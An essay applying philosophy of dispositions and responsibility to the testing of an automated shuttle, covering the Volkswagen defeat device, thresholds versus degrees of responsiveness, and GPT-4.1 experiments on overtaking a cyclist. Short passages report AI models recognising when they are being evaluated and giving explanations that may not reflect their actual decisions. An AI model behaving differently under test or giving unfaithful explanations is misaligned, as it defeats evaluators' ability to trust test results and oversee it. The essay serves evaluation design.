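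The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre diesels emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxide the standard allowed, and the 3.0-litre diesels up to nine times. The EPA formally accused the company over the smaller engines in September 2015 and over the larger ones that November. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a $1.5 billion civil settlement.

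For the whole car, "mimic" is a better label than "fink". The software was part of the car that Volkswagen sold, and the car's configuration was the same in the laboratory and on the road, so it was disposed all along to run cleanly in tests but not in traffic. "Fink" is a fair description if we consider only the engine and exhaust, without the software. The emissions controls did work in the laboratory, so those parts seem to have gained the disposition to run cleanly when the test began, just as the dead wire becomes live on contact.

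Even perfectly realistic test conditions might not have solved this problem, because the software responded to whether the car was in a test, which should have made no difference.

An operator can produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone. If she knows the assessors are coming on Tuesday, she may sleep well on Monday night and leave her phone in her bag during the test.

Some developers of general-purpose AI models have reported a related problem. Their system cards, which document a model's abilities and risks, describe signs that a model recognised when it was being evaluated. These signs do not show that the model behaves worse outside tests, but they weaken the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use. That inference requires that the model either cannot tell the two apart or behaves the same way in both. If a shuttle's planner used a model like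 this, a perfect record with dummies would be weaker evidence of how the shuttle would respond to children.

### Is the safeguard inside the system?

Whether a disposition survives interference may depend on whether the interference comes from inside or outside the thing that has it. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, accept that an outside intervener can leave a person's abilities intact, as when Claudius has a device in Laertes' brain but never has to use it. But they argue that interference from within, such as an addiction, abolishes those abilities. In a human-machine system, the override is often part of the system, so it may count as interference from within.

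Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference with a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile when the radiation gets too high. The uranium on its own is disposed to melt down. The uranium together with the raised rods is also disposed to melt down, but only finkishly, since the mechanism would lower the rods in time. The whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not disposed to melt down.

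Suppose the shuttle has a limiter that keeps its braking gentle so that standing patients don't fall. Without the limiter, the brakes can slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second, enough to stop for a child 10 metres ahead. The limiter reduces this to 1 metre per second every second, so the shuttle would hit her at about 15 km/h. The scanner, planner and brakes all work properly. Does the limiter mask the shuttle's disposition to stop for the child, or does the shuttle lack that disposition?

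Sungho Choi denies that a thing can have a disposition together with a built-in fink or mask for it. He imagines an object with the structure of a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would destroy that structure if anything struck the object. He says this object is not fragile. Cohen and Handfield use Choi's test of whether any exact duplicate of an object, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The packed glass passes because a duplicate without packing would break, but the object with built-in protection fails because every duplicate has the protection too.

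Handfield and Bird make the same point with lactose intolerance. Joon's body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so he sometimes adds lactase to his drinks. He is still lactose intolerant when he does. Jim's body produces lactase naturally, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote.

On the other side, Randolph Clarke describes a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that will sap his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, he still has a strong man's muscles, so it seems wrong to say he has become weak. Lauren Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with a skin that nobody can digest. Someone who swallows it whole will come to no harm, but the berry still seems poisonous, because peeling it would only expose poison that was already there. Likewise, engineers could make the shuttle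 stop in time just by removing the limiter, without adding anything.

Choi replies that this reasoning attributes too many dispositions. If a built-in mask leaves a disposition in place, aluminium would seem to have a hidden tendency to rust, because it has the kind of structure that makes metals rust but quickly forms a protective layer of oxide. A healthy bird would seem to have a hidden tendency to drop to the ground, because it has weight but can fly.

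Two proposals try to separate the plausible cases from the absurd ones. Handfield and Bird report Michael Fara's view that a thing keeps its disposition only if the internal interference is fairly temporary. Someone who gets stomach aches from lemons still has that tendency just after drinking milk that prevents the aches, but not after an operation that prevents them permanently.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, proposes that when we ascribe a disposition, we specify the circumstances and how often the response has to occur. A bird, for example, is disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. A boy playing football might count as disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20%. He can have both dispositions, and when he drops the ball on the way to scoring, the disposition to drop it masks the disposition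 to score. Ascribing opposite dispositions becomes absurd only when both are meant to be highly reliable in the same circumstances. Choi replies in *Against Intrinsic Interferers* (2017) that the attempt fails and that no principled distinction is in sight.

The dispute matters less for the limiter than it may seem. Because the limiter weakens the braking every time, the shuttle would not count as disposed to stop for a child 10 metres ahead on Fara's, Kittle's or Choi's view. Someone who follows Clarke and Ashwell further could insist that the disposition is present but masked. But both sides can agree that the scanner, planner and brakes would stop the shuttle in time without the limiter, that the shuttle would not stop in time with it, and that removing it would create a new configuration.

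To decide whether to approve the shuttle, the testers should judge the whole configuration, because that is what will encounter the child. After a collision, it would be no defence to say that the shuttle is responsive but its limiter masks the response. For repairs, it is more useful to know what each part can do, because the engineers can then decide whether to adjust the limiter or buy a better scanner.

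A company could exploit the gap between the two by choosing which part to talk about. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator whose processor can add any two numbers it receives, although its display and memory can hold only ten digits. They ask why we should judge the calculator by the processor alone rather than by the processor with its memory. The shuttle should be judged with its limiter, because the limiter will be on board whenever the shuttle carries patients. The testers should settle this before the test, so that nobody can later describe the limiter as an accessory made by another firm.

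The dispute is harder to avoid with an operator, because nobody can remove her tiredness and test her without it. Testers can use Fara's distinction as a rule. If a single phone call distracts her, they can say that the call masked her ability to stop the shuttle. But if her workload distracts her on every shift, they should say that the system does not reliably respond through her, however good her eyesight is.

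### How can testers uncover a hidden response?

The simplest remedy is to test without warning. Assessors could choose the day and place a dummy on the shuttle's usual route without telling the operator. This would catch an operator who puts her phone away only for announced tests. It is less reliable with software, which may respond to the dummy or to the empty road around it. Some sign of the test will nearly always remain, because assessors cannot use a real child or leave a dummy in busy traffic. They can vary the signs they know about, for example by running the same scenario with and without traffic cones, but they may miss others.

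Records from real use avoid this problem because there is no test to recognise. Regulators confronted Volkswagen after researchers at West Virginia University found that its cars' emissions in real driving differed from those in tests. Cars produce emissions on every journey, but a child crouches in front of the shuttle perhaps twice a year. The shuttle's testers would therefore have to compare more common behaviour, such as how early the planner slows for ordinary pedestrians or how quickly the operator answers routine alerts. If the operator takes two seconds in tests and six on normal shifts, the tests overstate how quickly she usually responds.

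Real use can also hide a disposition. If the operator always presses the button first, the logs will not show whether the planner would have braked. Testers can find out by removing one safeguard at a time. Running the trial without the operator shows what the software does alone, and switching off the automatic braking shows what the operator does alone. If the shuttle stops for the child in the usual setup but not without the operator, the operator's actions have been hiding a fault in the software.

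These trials have to be run on a closed track, and their results apply to the remaining parts, not the whole shuttle. Removing parts can also change how the rest behave. If the software slows the shuttle to walking pace whenever it loses contact with the operator's desk, disconnecting the desk will make the software look safer than it is at normal speed. The testers could avoid this by leaving the desk connected and asking the operator not to press anything.

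Finally, an inspector can look inside the system for whatever would produce the response and for anything that would interfere with it, which follows Lewis's idea of a causal basis. American law takes a similar approach to cars by prohibiting defeat devices, which the EPA describes as any device that bypasses, defeats or disables a required part of the emission controls. A company can therefore break the law by installing such a device, even if the car passes its test. A week after first accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices.

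Inspection works best when a person wrote the rule that the inspector is looking for. An engineer reading the shuttle's code could find the limiter or the hand-over rule in an afternoon. A planner that learned from examples may have no line of code for recognising a test, even if it behaves differently in one. Even when the scanner, planner and brakes all work, something may still stop the shuttle from responding, just as packing stops the fragile glass from breaking. The inspector therefore has to follow the whole path from the child to the wheels and check what could block the signal at each point. Part of that path may run through the operator, who can't be inspected this way, so testers have to rely on unannounced tests and records of her ordinary shifts.

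## Is responsiveness a matter of degree or of passing a threshold?

Suppose the testers have chosen fair scenarios and found anything that might hide the shuttle's responses, and the shuttle stops for 97 of every 100 people who cross in front of it. We could call it responsive because 97 is enough, or call it highly responsive and say that 98 would be slightly better. The first answer requires somebody to decide how many stops are enough, while the second requires a scale that can compare shuttles with different faults.

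### Drawing a line

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsiveness as a matter of passing a threshold. As Coates and Swenson note, they hold that a person either has or lacks moral responsibility for a given act, and that only blameworthiness varies in degree. This lets them hold Fred responsible for missing the wedding without wanting to blame him. Their definition of moderate responsiveness requires a mechanism to react in at least one scenario and to have a regular enough pattern of recognition. A mechanism either meets each condition or does not, even though the definition's phrase "to the extent that" suggests a matter of degree.

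Courts have used similar thresholds and found them awkward. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, describes how English and Scottish law treated defendants who were only partly insane. In the seventeenth century the English jurist Matthew Hale accepted that partial insanity existed but thought it excused nobody. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie argued that if complete madness removed all punishment, partial madness should reduce it. In 1867 a Scottish judge invited a jury to convict a defendant of culpable homicide instead of murder because the defendant's state of mind, though not insanity, was an extenuating circumstance.

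Kaiserman concludes that the law had imposed a two-way division on something continuous. That seems right, but the Scottish solution was to add a third verdict, and a jury still had to choose one of the three. An approving authority is in much the same position, because it has to decide whether the shuttle may carry patients, however finely testers measure it.

### Marcia and Thomas

Coates and Swenson keep Fischer and Ravizza's threshold and add degrees of responsiveness above it. Marcia was too depressed to go to the airport, and Thomas stayed in to watch a film. Both pass the threshold, since either would have left home if there had been a fire, but most people would blame Thomas more.

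A natural explanation is that going to the airport was harder for Marcia. Coates and Swenson define "harder" by the distance between the actual situation and the nearest scenario in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason. That scenario is close for Thomas but remote for Marcia, because her depression would have kept her on the couch in most variations of that afternoon. The more remote the scenario is, the less reactive the person is, and so the less responsible.

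Distance does not explain every difference in responsibility. Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, each rob a shop. Both would have held back if they had noticed a security camera, and both could easily have noticed one, so they are about equally reactive by this measure. Coates and Swenson think Alexandra is less responsible because she is less receptive. Teenagers recognise fewer moral reasons than adults do and apply those less consistently.

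Consistency also has degrees. Larry has little money to spare and thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket. If he did not also think $500 was too much, his pattern would be harder to understand, but he would be far less irrational than someone who objected to paying $1,000 but not $1,001.

One objection is that bigots also recognise fewer moral reasons, and people do not usually think this makes them less responsible. Coates and Swenson reply that many bigots are to blame for this failure, because they spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts when they could still see the reasons against it. They accept that bigots are slightly less responsible if their upbringing caused the failure. Similarly, a shuttle's history matters when we ask whom to blame for its failure to detect wheelchair users, since the company may have chosen a cheap set of training pictures, but that history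 does not change how poorly the shuttle detects them.

### What is wrong with measuring nearness?

In a discussion of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Kaiserman objects to using distance as a measure of ability. In the example, Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake that Becky has poisoned. She nearly told him about the poison, and if she had, he would have left the cake alone. A scenario in which Alan refuses the cake is therefore much closer than it would otherwise have been, but he is no better at resisting cake.

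Marcia's case raises the same problem. Suppose her neighbour almost set the building on fire that afternoon. The scenario in which she runs outside is then close, so by Coates and Swenson's measure she is more responsible for not getting to the airport, although her depression is unchanged.

Coates and Swenson do have a rule that excludes some irrelevant facts. They consider only the chain of causes that led to an act and ignore anything causally isolated from it, so that idle safeguards like the device in Jones's head don't affect anyone's responsibility. The rule excludes the device, but it is less clear that it excludes Becky, since Alan ate the cake partly because she kept quiet.

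The rule would also be bad for testing the shuttle. When the shuttle leaves an empty stop, the software that suppresses emergency braking plays no part in its departure, so it is as idle as Jones's device. But testers who ignored that software would miss what makes the shuttle dangerous when a child appears.

One of the two other scales Kaiserman mentions replaces the distance with a fraction. Adapted to the shuttle, the score would be the distance to the nearest scenario with a child, divided by the distance to the nearest scenario with a child in which the shuttle stops. If the shuttle would stop in the nearest scenario with a child, the two distances are equal and the score is 1. If the scenario in which it stops is four times as far away, the score is 0.25. A shuttle no longer scores lower just because children rarely appear on its route. After a real collision with a child, however,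 the top of the fraction is zero because there was a child in the actual situation, so the score is zero however close the shuttle came to stopping. There is also no established way to measure these distances. Testers would have to decide whether a ten-degree change in the angle of the sun is a bigger difference than 20 centimetres of a child's height.

The other scale is the proportion of relevant scenarios in which the response occurs. Testers can count these scenarios, so every percentage given for the shuttle so far has been a proportion. This measure can give a different result from nearness. The shuttle that misses children only in low sun responds in 97 of 100 scenarios, but on an evening run with the sun in its lens, the nearest scenario in which it responds may be quite different from the actual one. Unlike nearness, a proportion also depends on which scenarios the testers include.

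Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, connects praise and blame with how difficult an act is. But difficulty can mean at least two things, how much effort an act takes and how likely it is to fail. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, points out that trying to hit the bullseye at darts takes little effort but usually fails, while cooking a three-course meal takes a lot of effort but usually succeeds. Both effort and reliability matter for an operator, who may check ten screens every few seconds reliably for the first hour but find it exhausting by the sixth. The scanner makes no effort, so only its reliability matters.

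In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) holds that an action is free to the extent that the person was sensitive, in acting, to the reasons for and against it. The later article explains this in terms of causes. Several causes can produce an action together, and some can contribute more than others, just as co-authors can contribute unequally to a book. The person is responsible for the action to the extent that reasons, and the absence of contrary reasons, contributed to it.

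In Kaiserman's example, a child resists one marshmallow now to get two later, but would have given in if the marshmallow had been another colour or there had been more distractions in the room. So the child deserves only part of the credit. Similarly, the jacket shuttle would deserve only part of the credit for stopping in front of a man in bright clothes. Investigators can use this approach to grade a single stop after it has happened, if they can work out how much each cause contributed. It is less useful for approving a shuttle, because approval depends mostly on stops that have not happened yet.

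### How responsive should the shuttle have to be?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) do not want to disqualify a system for working with probabilities, as most machine learning does. They suggest that in practice we may need to set "a reasonable threshold" for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a particular purpose. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds it unclear whether their account is all or nothing. Ratti adapts it to scientists' control over their tools and treats control as a continuum, which increases as a tool meets the tracking and tracing conditions more fully. The 2018 account seems to need both degrees and a threshold, since it describes levels of responsiveness and requires a sufficient level.

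It does not specify who should decide what is sufficient. The shuttle company knows most about the system, but it pays for every false stop and delay, while other people suffer most of the harm if the shuttle fails to detect a child. The hospital has a similar conflict because it wants its patients to arrive on time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the traffic rules to society, acting through a public authority, and the same arrangement makes sense here. An authority can hear from people who will never ride the shuttle but have to cross the road in front of it. The hospital could still demand more than the authority's minimum.

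The authority needs grounds for its number, and the most obvious are how much harm a failure does and how often the situation arises. Suppose a child crouches in front of the shuttle twice a year, and the authority decides that the service should hit a child no more than once in 100 years. If m is the share of children the shuttle misses, then 2 × m must be at most 0.01, so the shuttle has to respond to at least 99.5% of them. If the hospital then buys 19 more identical shuttles, there are 40 such situations a year, and a response rate of 99.5% would lead to a collision about every five years. To keep to one in 100 years, each shuttle would have to respond to 99.975%. The required rate rises even though the machine is the same, so "reasonable" cannot be a property of the machine alone.

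The authority also has to consider what people would do without the service. If it sets the threshold so high that no shuttle can meet it, patients may come by car, and their drivers may hit more children than the shuttle would have. This is a good argument for comparing the shuttle with human drivers, as the EU's rules do. But it can justify too low a threshold if the comparison is with the worst drivers, or if the company could cheaply have done better than the average driver.

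A shuttle that brakes for every shadow could respond to nearly 100% of children, but it would throw standing patients to the floor. A requirement to stop for at least a certain share of children should therefore come with a second threshold that limits how often the shuttle stops unnecessarily.

### When a good average hides a total failure

Suppose that 95% of the times a shuttle should stop, somebody is in front of it, and the other 5% of the time, a cyclist is crossing from the side. System A responds to 99% of the people in front and to no cyclists, because its side cameras cannot trigger the brakes. System B responds to 90% of each group.

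- System A: 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 0% = 94.05%
- System B: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 90% = 90%

System A has the better average, but it would hit every cyclist. Other ways of combining the same results rank System B first.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all occasions | 94.05% | 90% |
| Average of the two types of reason | 49.5% | 90% |
| Result for the worst type | 0% | 90% |

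The first row depends on how many cyclists there are. If they made up more than one in 11 occasions, System B would lead in that row too, even though neither system had changed. The row also counts all failures as equally bad. If missing a cyclist were just over 1.9 times as bad as missing somebody in front, perhaps because the shuttle hits cyclists at a higher speed, System B would do less harm overall.

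System B is not clearly better. Over 1,000 occasions, System A misses about 60 people and System B misses 100. If the failures do equal harm, about 40 more people get hurt with System B. System A's fault is also easier to describe and therefore easier to contain. The city could put up a fence to keep cyclists off the route, but a fence wouldn't prevent System B's failures, because it misses one person in ten for reasons that may be impossible to predict.

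The opposing argument concerns who bears the risk. With System B, a cyclist and a pedestrian each have a 90% chance that the shuttle will stop. With System A, cyclists have no chance, and the pedestrians' better chances don't help them. A cyclist can't learn from System A's 94.05% average whether the shuttle responds to people like her, because the average covers the whole set of occasions and she will be in only one of them.

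The choice of measure matters because neither system is better on every type of reason. If a software update raised System B to 92% for people in front and 95% for cyclists, it would be an improvement on any sensible scale, and nobody would need to combine the figures. But when one system does better for some people and worse for others, combining the figures into a single number requires a moral decision about how much each failure counts, however precisely the number is reported.

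A single number can still be useful for limited purposes. An engineer can compare two versions of the front scanner by the share of people each detects, because both figures concern the same type of reason on the same route. A hospital can add up expected injuries when choosing between services that have already passed separate tests. Neither number represents the system's responsiveness as a whole, and it is hard to think of a case where a single number should.

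### The reliable person who still makes mistakes

Even a system that does well on every type of reason will sometimes fail. Sripada (2019) argues in *The Fallibility Paradox* that such failures are a problem for reasons-responsiveness theories of people.

The example uses the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in green letters, and have to name the colour of the letters. The habit of reading interferes. People typically make errors on 5% to 10% of trials where the word and the colour differ. Rewards for accuracy help up to a point, but very large rewards can make performance worse, and almost nobody completes a long experiment without errors.

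Fei is deeply committed to doing her best, and she gets 996 of 1,000 trials right. By any normal standard her mechanism is responsive to reasons, and it is the same mechanism throughout. So the theory implies that she acts from a responsive mechanism even on the four trials she gets wrong, and is morally responsible for those errors. Sripada finds this hard to believe, because she is powerless to prevent making a few errors.

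Raising the threshold would not help. Fei would pass any standard short of perfection, and if responsibility required perfection, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Sripada considers several other replies:

- *A different mechanism operates on the error trials.* He answers that psychologists' models of the task describe one process throughout. Attention pushes the developing decision towards the right answer, and random noise in the brain occasionally pushes it the other way.
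- *We can tell the mechanisms apart by whether the answer expresses Fei's goals and values.* This does separate the 996 from the four. But he thinks it gives up the theory for a rival, on which people are responsible for actions that express what they value.
- *We should test the whole person, not a mechanism.* He thinks this makes little difference, presumably because Fei as a person is just as reliable as her mechanism.

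Sripada prefers the rival view. Fei's errors conflict with everything she is trying to do, so she is not responsible for them.

Fischer and Ravizza could answer as they did about Fred, that Fei is responsible for the errors but not to blame for them. The claim that she is powerless also has a gap. If each trial carries a 0.4% chance of error and the trials are independent, her chance of getting all 1,000 right is 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. She is therefore very likely to make at least one error, but she may still have been able to answer correctly on each particular trial.

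Storrs-Fox develops this point with the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt that he could have holed in exactly those conditions. Being able to do something does not guarantee doing it. But Storrs-Fox agrees with Sripada that such failures can excuse a person. Adelle has a slight seizure that makes her arm a little harder to control. She could have kept control, but the seizure causes her to hit Ed with a crowbar. Amelie has an equally slight seizure, which has no effect, and hits Ed because she decides to. Both were equally reliable beforehand, but only Adelle has an excuse, because the excuse depends on what caused the particular failure, and we can't learn that from a success rate.

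Suppose the shuttle responds to 99.6% of people, passes its test and then hits a man on the crossing. The approval may still have been justified, since the authority knew that some failures would occur. But it doesn't show that the shuttle was capable of stopping for this man, because "responsive" describes the configuration across many scenarios, while the investigators have to explain a single collision.

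They can start by recreating the scene with small changes. If the shuttle stops in nearly every version, the failure was probably a rare slip, like Fei's. If it fails in nearly every version, it has a problem with this kind of scene that doesn't show up in the overall figure. This check matters more for a machine than for Fei, whose trials are all alike and whose errors come from noise. Software often makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so the 0.4% of cases where the shuttle fails could consist almost entirely of wheelchair users in the rain.

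The operator is in Fei's position if she watches carefully and, very rarely, presses the button too late. Blaming her for that would be harsh. But if she missed the man because she was watching television, she cannot excuse herself by pointing out that even careful operators miss 0.4% of people, just as Amelie cannot blame her seizure.

The company has less of an excuse than either of them. Fei cannot replace her brain, but the company chose a system that it knew would miss about four people in 1,000, and it could have chosen another or added a second detector. If the second detector also missed 0.4% and the two failed independently, together they would miss 16 people in a million instead of 4,000. Their failures might not be independent, since the same rain could affect both. Nobody can change the miss rate during a shift, but somebody accepted it beforehand and should be able to say why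 it was acceptable.

### A minimum for each type of reason

The most workable answer for a system combines a threshold with degrees. For each type of reason, the authority sets a minimum share of occasions on which the system must respond, and the system passes only if it meets every minimum. Among systems that pass, higher shares are better, and buyers can compare them by whatever they care about most.

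This follows the structure of Coates and Swenson's account, in which people first meet a minimum and then differ in degree, but it sets a separate minimum for each type of reason. A system that fails to detect any cyclists therefore cannot make up for it by being excellent with pedestrians.

Suppose both minimums are 85%. System A fails and System B passes. A third system, C, also passes, responding to 97% of people in front and 86% of cyclists. It is slightly worse than System B for cyclists and much better for everyone else, with an average of 96.45%. The average is a reasonable guide here because no group has fallen below a level that the authority was prepared to defend to its members. Some people would still prefer System B because they think the worst-off group should do as well as possible, and the combined reading does not rule out that view.

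These minimums approve System B and reject System A, even though B misses about 40 more people per 1,000. That is a reason to raise the minimum for people in front, not to accept a shuttle that never stops for cyclists. If that minimum is 95%, Systems A and B both fail and only System C passes. The minimums need not be equal. Waiting for 85% of late patients may be acceptable even though stopping for 85% of children is not.

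How the authority divides reasons into types matters more. If the types are too broad, a system can score 97% while failing to respond to reasons that concern wheelchair users. But if they are so narrow that every occasion is its own type, a minimum score for each type would mean that the system may never fail. A sensible rule is to separate two groups if the system could plausibly treat them differently, or if one group could fairly object to being averaged with the other.

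Any minimum also separates systems that barely differ. A shuttle that responds to 84.9% of cyclists is almost as good as one that responds to 85.1%, so it seems arbitrary to ban the first and license the second. The authority can reduce this problem as the Scottish court did, by adding an intermediate verdict. It could let the first shuttle run only at walking pace, or only with an attendant on board. Either would be a new configuration, so the testers would have to measure its responses to cyclists again before anyone relied on it.

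## What have experiments on driving systems shown?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have started to test driving software and drivers with the tracking condition in mind. Several of their studies use the same scenario, in which a car is following a cyclist on a two-way road. Double solid yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty. Staying behind delays the passenger and may make the cyclist uneasy, but overtaking would break the law. The researchers took the scenario from a video of a self-driving Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time.

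### Thirteen reasons and a cyclist

CARE-Drive is the most direct of these tests. Suryana and colleagues gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, and to two smaller versions of it, mini and nano. In each run, the model received a simulated view from the driver's seat and a written description that included the cyclist's speed (13 km/h), the distance to the cyclist (10 metres) and how long the car had been following. The model had to choose between staying behind and overtaking, and explain its choice.

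In some runs the instructions also contained 13 kinds of human reasons, such as safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness and care for the environment. The model always had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against one another. In some runs the researchers also told the model to reason step by step, or to work through the benefits and risks of both options. Because these models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran each set-up 30 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the model overtook on an empty road after following the cyclist for 24 seconds.

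| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of reasons, any style of reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| List of reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| List of reasons, both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The list clearly made a difference, although even 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate somewhat below 100%. But road conditions are the same in the first row as in the others. The list works like a standing rule, and the shuttle's standing rules are part of its configuration. So this comparison shows that people can change the model's decisions by rewriting its instructions, which is a useful kind of control. It does not show whether a model with fixed instructions responds to conditions on the road.

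The experiment also doesn't show which reasons mattered, because the researchers always supplied all 13 together. Efficiency alone might have led the model to overtake, or the model might have overtaken after any text that presented the law as one consideration among many. Testing the model with an irrelevant list of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations, as would testing it with 13 lists that each left out a different reason.

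It is also unclear how long the model's explanations could be in the two sets of runs that scored 30 out of 30. The paper's description of its method allows any length, but its results section gives a limit of a few sentences. The researchers later repeated the scene with both settings. With short explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook in 29 of 30 runs under either style of reasoning. With unlimited explanations, it overtook in 15 of 30 runs when reasoning step by step and in 23 of 30 when working through both options. The original results therefore look more like those from the short setting. If the true rate were 23 in 30, a perfect score would occur in only about one in 3,000 sets of 30 runs.

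### A short answer or a long one?

The researchers then tried two more scenes, one with an oncoming car and one with a car behind. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when it worked through both options.

| Scene | Overtook, unlimited explanation | Overtook, short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind | 40% | 3% |

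Asking for a short explanation cut overtaking from 93% to 0% when a car was oncoming, but raised it from 77% to 97% on the empty road. Having less room to reason therefore did not make the model more cautious in general, and it distinguished the two situations almost perfectly. When it gave long explanations, it overtook slightly more often with a car coming than on the empty road, though the difference of 28 runs against 23 could be chance.

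Which column is better depends partly on whether 8.5 seconds is enough time to pass. Suryana and colleagues consider it a cautious margin, because drivers in an earlier study overtook cyclists with an average of about 3.3 seconds to spare. They therefore count the 93% as close agreement with experts who favoured overtaking. But those experts were considering a road with an empty oncoming lane, so their opinion doesn't establish whether to overtake when a car is approaching.

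The researchers also checked 360 explanations from these runs and from the matching runs with step-by-step reasoning. Every explanation included a statement that crossing the lines was illegal, but the share of runs that ended in overtaking ranged from 0% to 97%. If the explanations are accurate, the model detected the illegality every time, and something else determined how much it affected the decision.

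The model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its decisions. Suryana and colleagues note earlier research which found that a language model's explanation can be a justification that played no part in the decision. A model could overtake for some other reason and still mention the yellow lines in its explanation. The changes in the model's decisions are better evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed in the input. Those changes show that the input affected the decisions, but not what happened inside the model.

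### Which facts changed the decision?

The second stage of CARE-Drive is closer to a test of responsiveness, because the list of reasons stayed the same while the facts varied. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to work through both options in scenes that always included an oncoming car. They combined five times to collision (from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), three following times (12, 18 and 24 seconds), a car behind or none, and a passenger in a hurry or not. They tested each of these 60 combinations with both short and unlimited explanations, and ran each of the resulting 120 conditions 30 times, for a total of 3,600 runs.

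The researchers summarised the results with odds ratios. The odds of overtaking are the chance that the model overtakes divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. The starting case has the oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on the explanation. The researchers' statistical model gives a 12.4% chance of overtaking here, so the odds are 0.124 ÷ 0.876, or about 0.142. Increasing the time to collision to 8.5 seconds multiplies the odds by 20.4, to about 2.9, or a 74.3% chance of overtaking.

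| Change from the starting case | Odds ratio | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Collision 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 0.95 (no clear effect) | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The effect of time to collision is the best evidence in the study that the model responds to a reason. A short time to collision is a strong reason not to pull out, and the model usually stayed behind when the gap was small. But after 18 or 24 seconds of following, overtaking levelled off as the gap grew and in some conditions fell again. A wider gap weakens the reason to stay behind, so it should never make overtaking less likely.

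The picture was also the same in all 120 conditions. The time to collision, the car behind and the passenger appeared only in the text. The results therefore show how the model responds to a time to collision stated in writing. A car on the road would first have to estimate the gap from its sensors, and an error there could make its later decisions wrong.

Mentioning that the passenger was in a hurry more than halved the model's odds of overtaking, although hurry is, if anything, a reason to overtake. The model may have treated the word "hurry" as a warning against haste, as a careful driver might. Testers could check this by giving the same information neutrally, for instance by saying that the passenger has a meeting at nine.

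The effect of a car behind is harder to explain. It almost quadrupled the odds of overtaking in the second stage, but on the otherwise empty road it had reduced overtaking from 77% to 40%. The effect might depend on whether another car is approaching, but it is difficult to see why it should reverse. A single odds ratio cannot show such reversals, because the statistical model assumes that each change multiplies the odds by the same amount in every condition. Similarly, the overall effect of following time was close to zero, but with short explanations, overtaking rose somewhat the longer the car had followed.

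Limiting the length of the explanation had the largest effect, dividing the odds by about 66. The number of sentences a model may write has no bearing on whether it is safe to pass a cyclist. GPT-4.1 arguably does much of its reasoning in the text it writes, so a short limit may be more like tiredness in an operator than an irrelevant fact such as the colour of a coat. But a tired operator should still stop for a child, and a developer who changed the limit to save time could unintentionally change how the car drives.

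Explanations of unlimited length took 17 to 20 seconds on average, and short ones took four to six. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision, the gap would probably have closed before the long answer arrived. Suryana and colleagues used short explanations when they let the model direct a car in a driving simulator. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when another car was coming. But in the 60 conditions with short explanations, the model almost never overtook, whatever the gap. So the model's decisions depended least on the facts in the setting that was fast enough to use.

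### Is overtaking the right answer?

Suryana and colleagues chose the style of reasoning for the second stage largely by how often it agreed with experts, and agreeing always meant overtaking the cyclist. A model that overtook in every situation would have agreed with them every time, so the selection needed at least one scene in which staying behind was clearly right.

The experts' verdict and the 13 kinds of reasons both come from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 18 specialists in fields such as engineering, ethics, psychology and law. The specialists watched a short video of the cyclist problem and answered questions mainly about what would happen next and why. Several added that the car *should* overtake, and one, the only legal specialist, said it should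 follow. CARE-Drive treats this as a clear majority for overtaking, but it seems to be a majority only of those who volunteered an opinion.

The video's description also mentioned a passenger who had to reach an important meeting on time. CARE-Drive's first runs had no such passenger. When the researchers added one, the model became less likely to follow the experts' recommendation.

The list of reasons may itself bias the model towards overtaking, even though no item on it recommends overtaking. In the interviews, the specialists supported following mostly with the law and safety, but they gave a wider range of reasons for overtaking, including efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Including every kind of reason could therefore give overtaking more support in the model.

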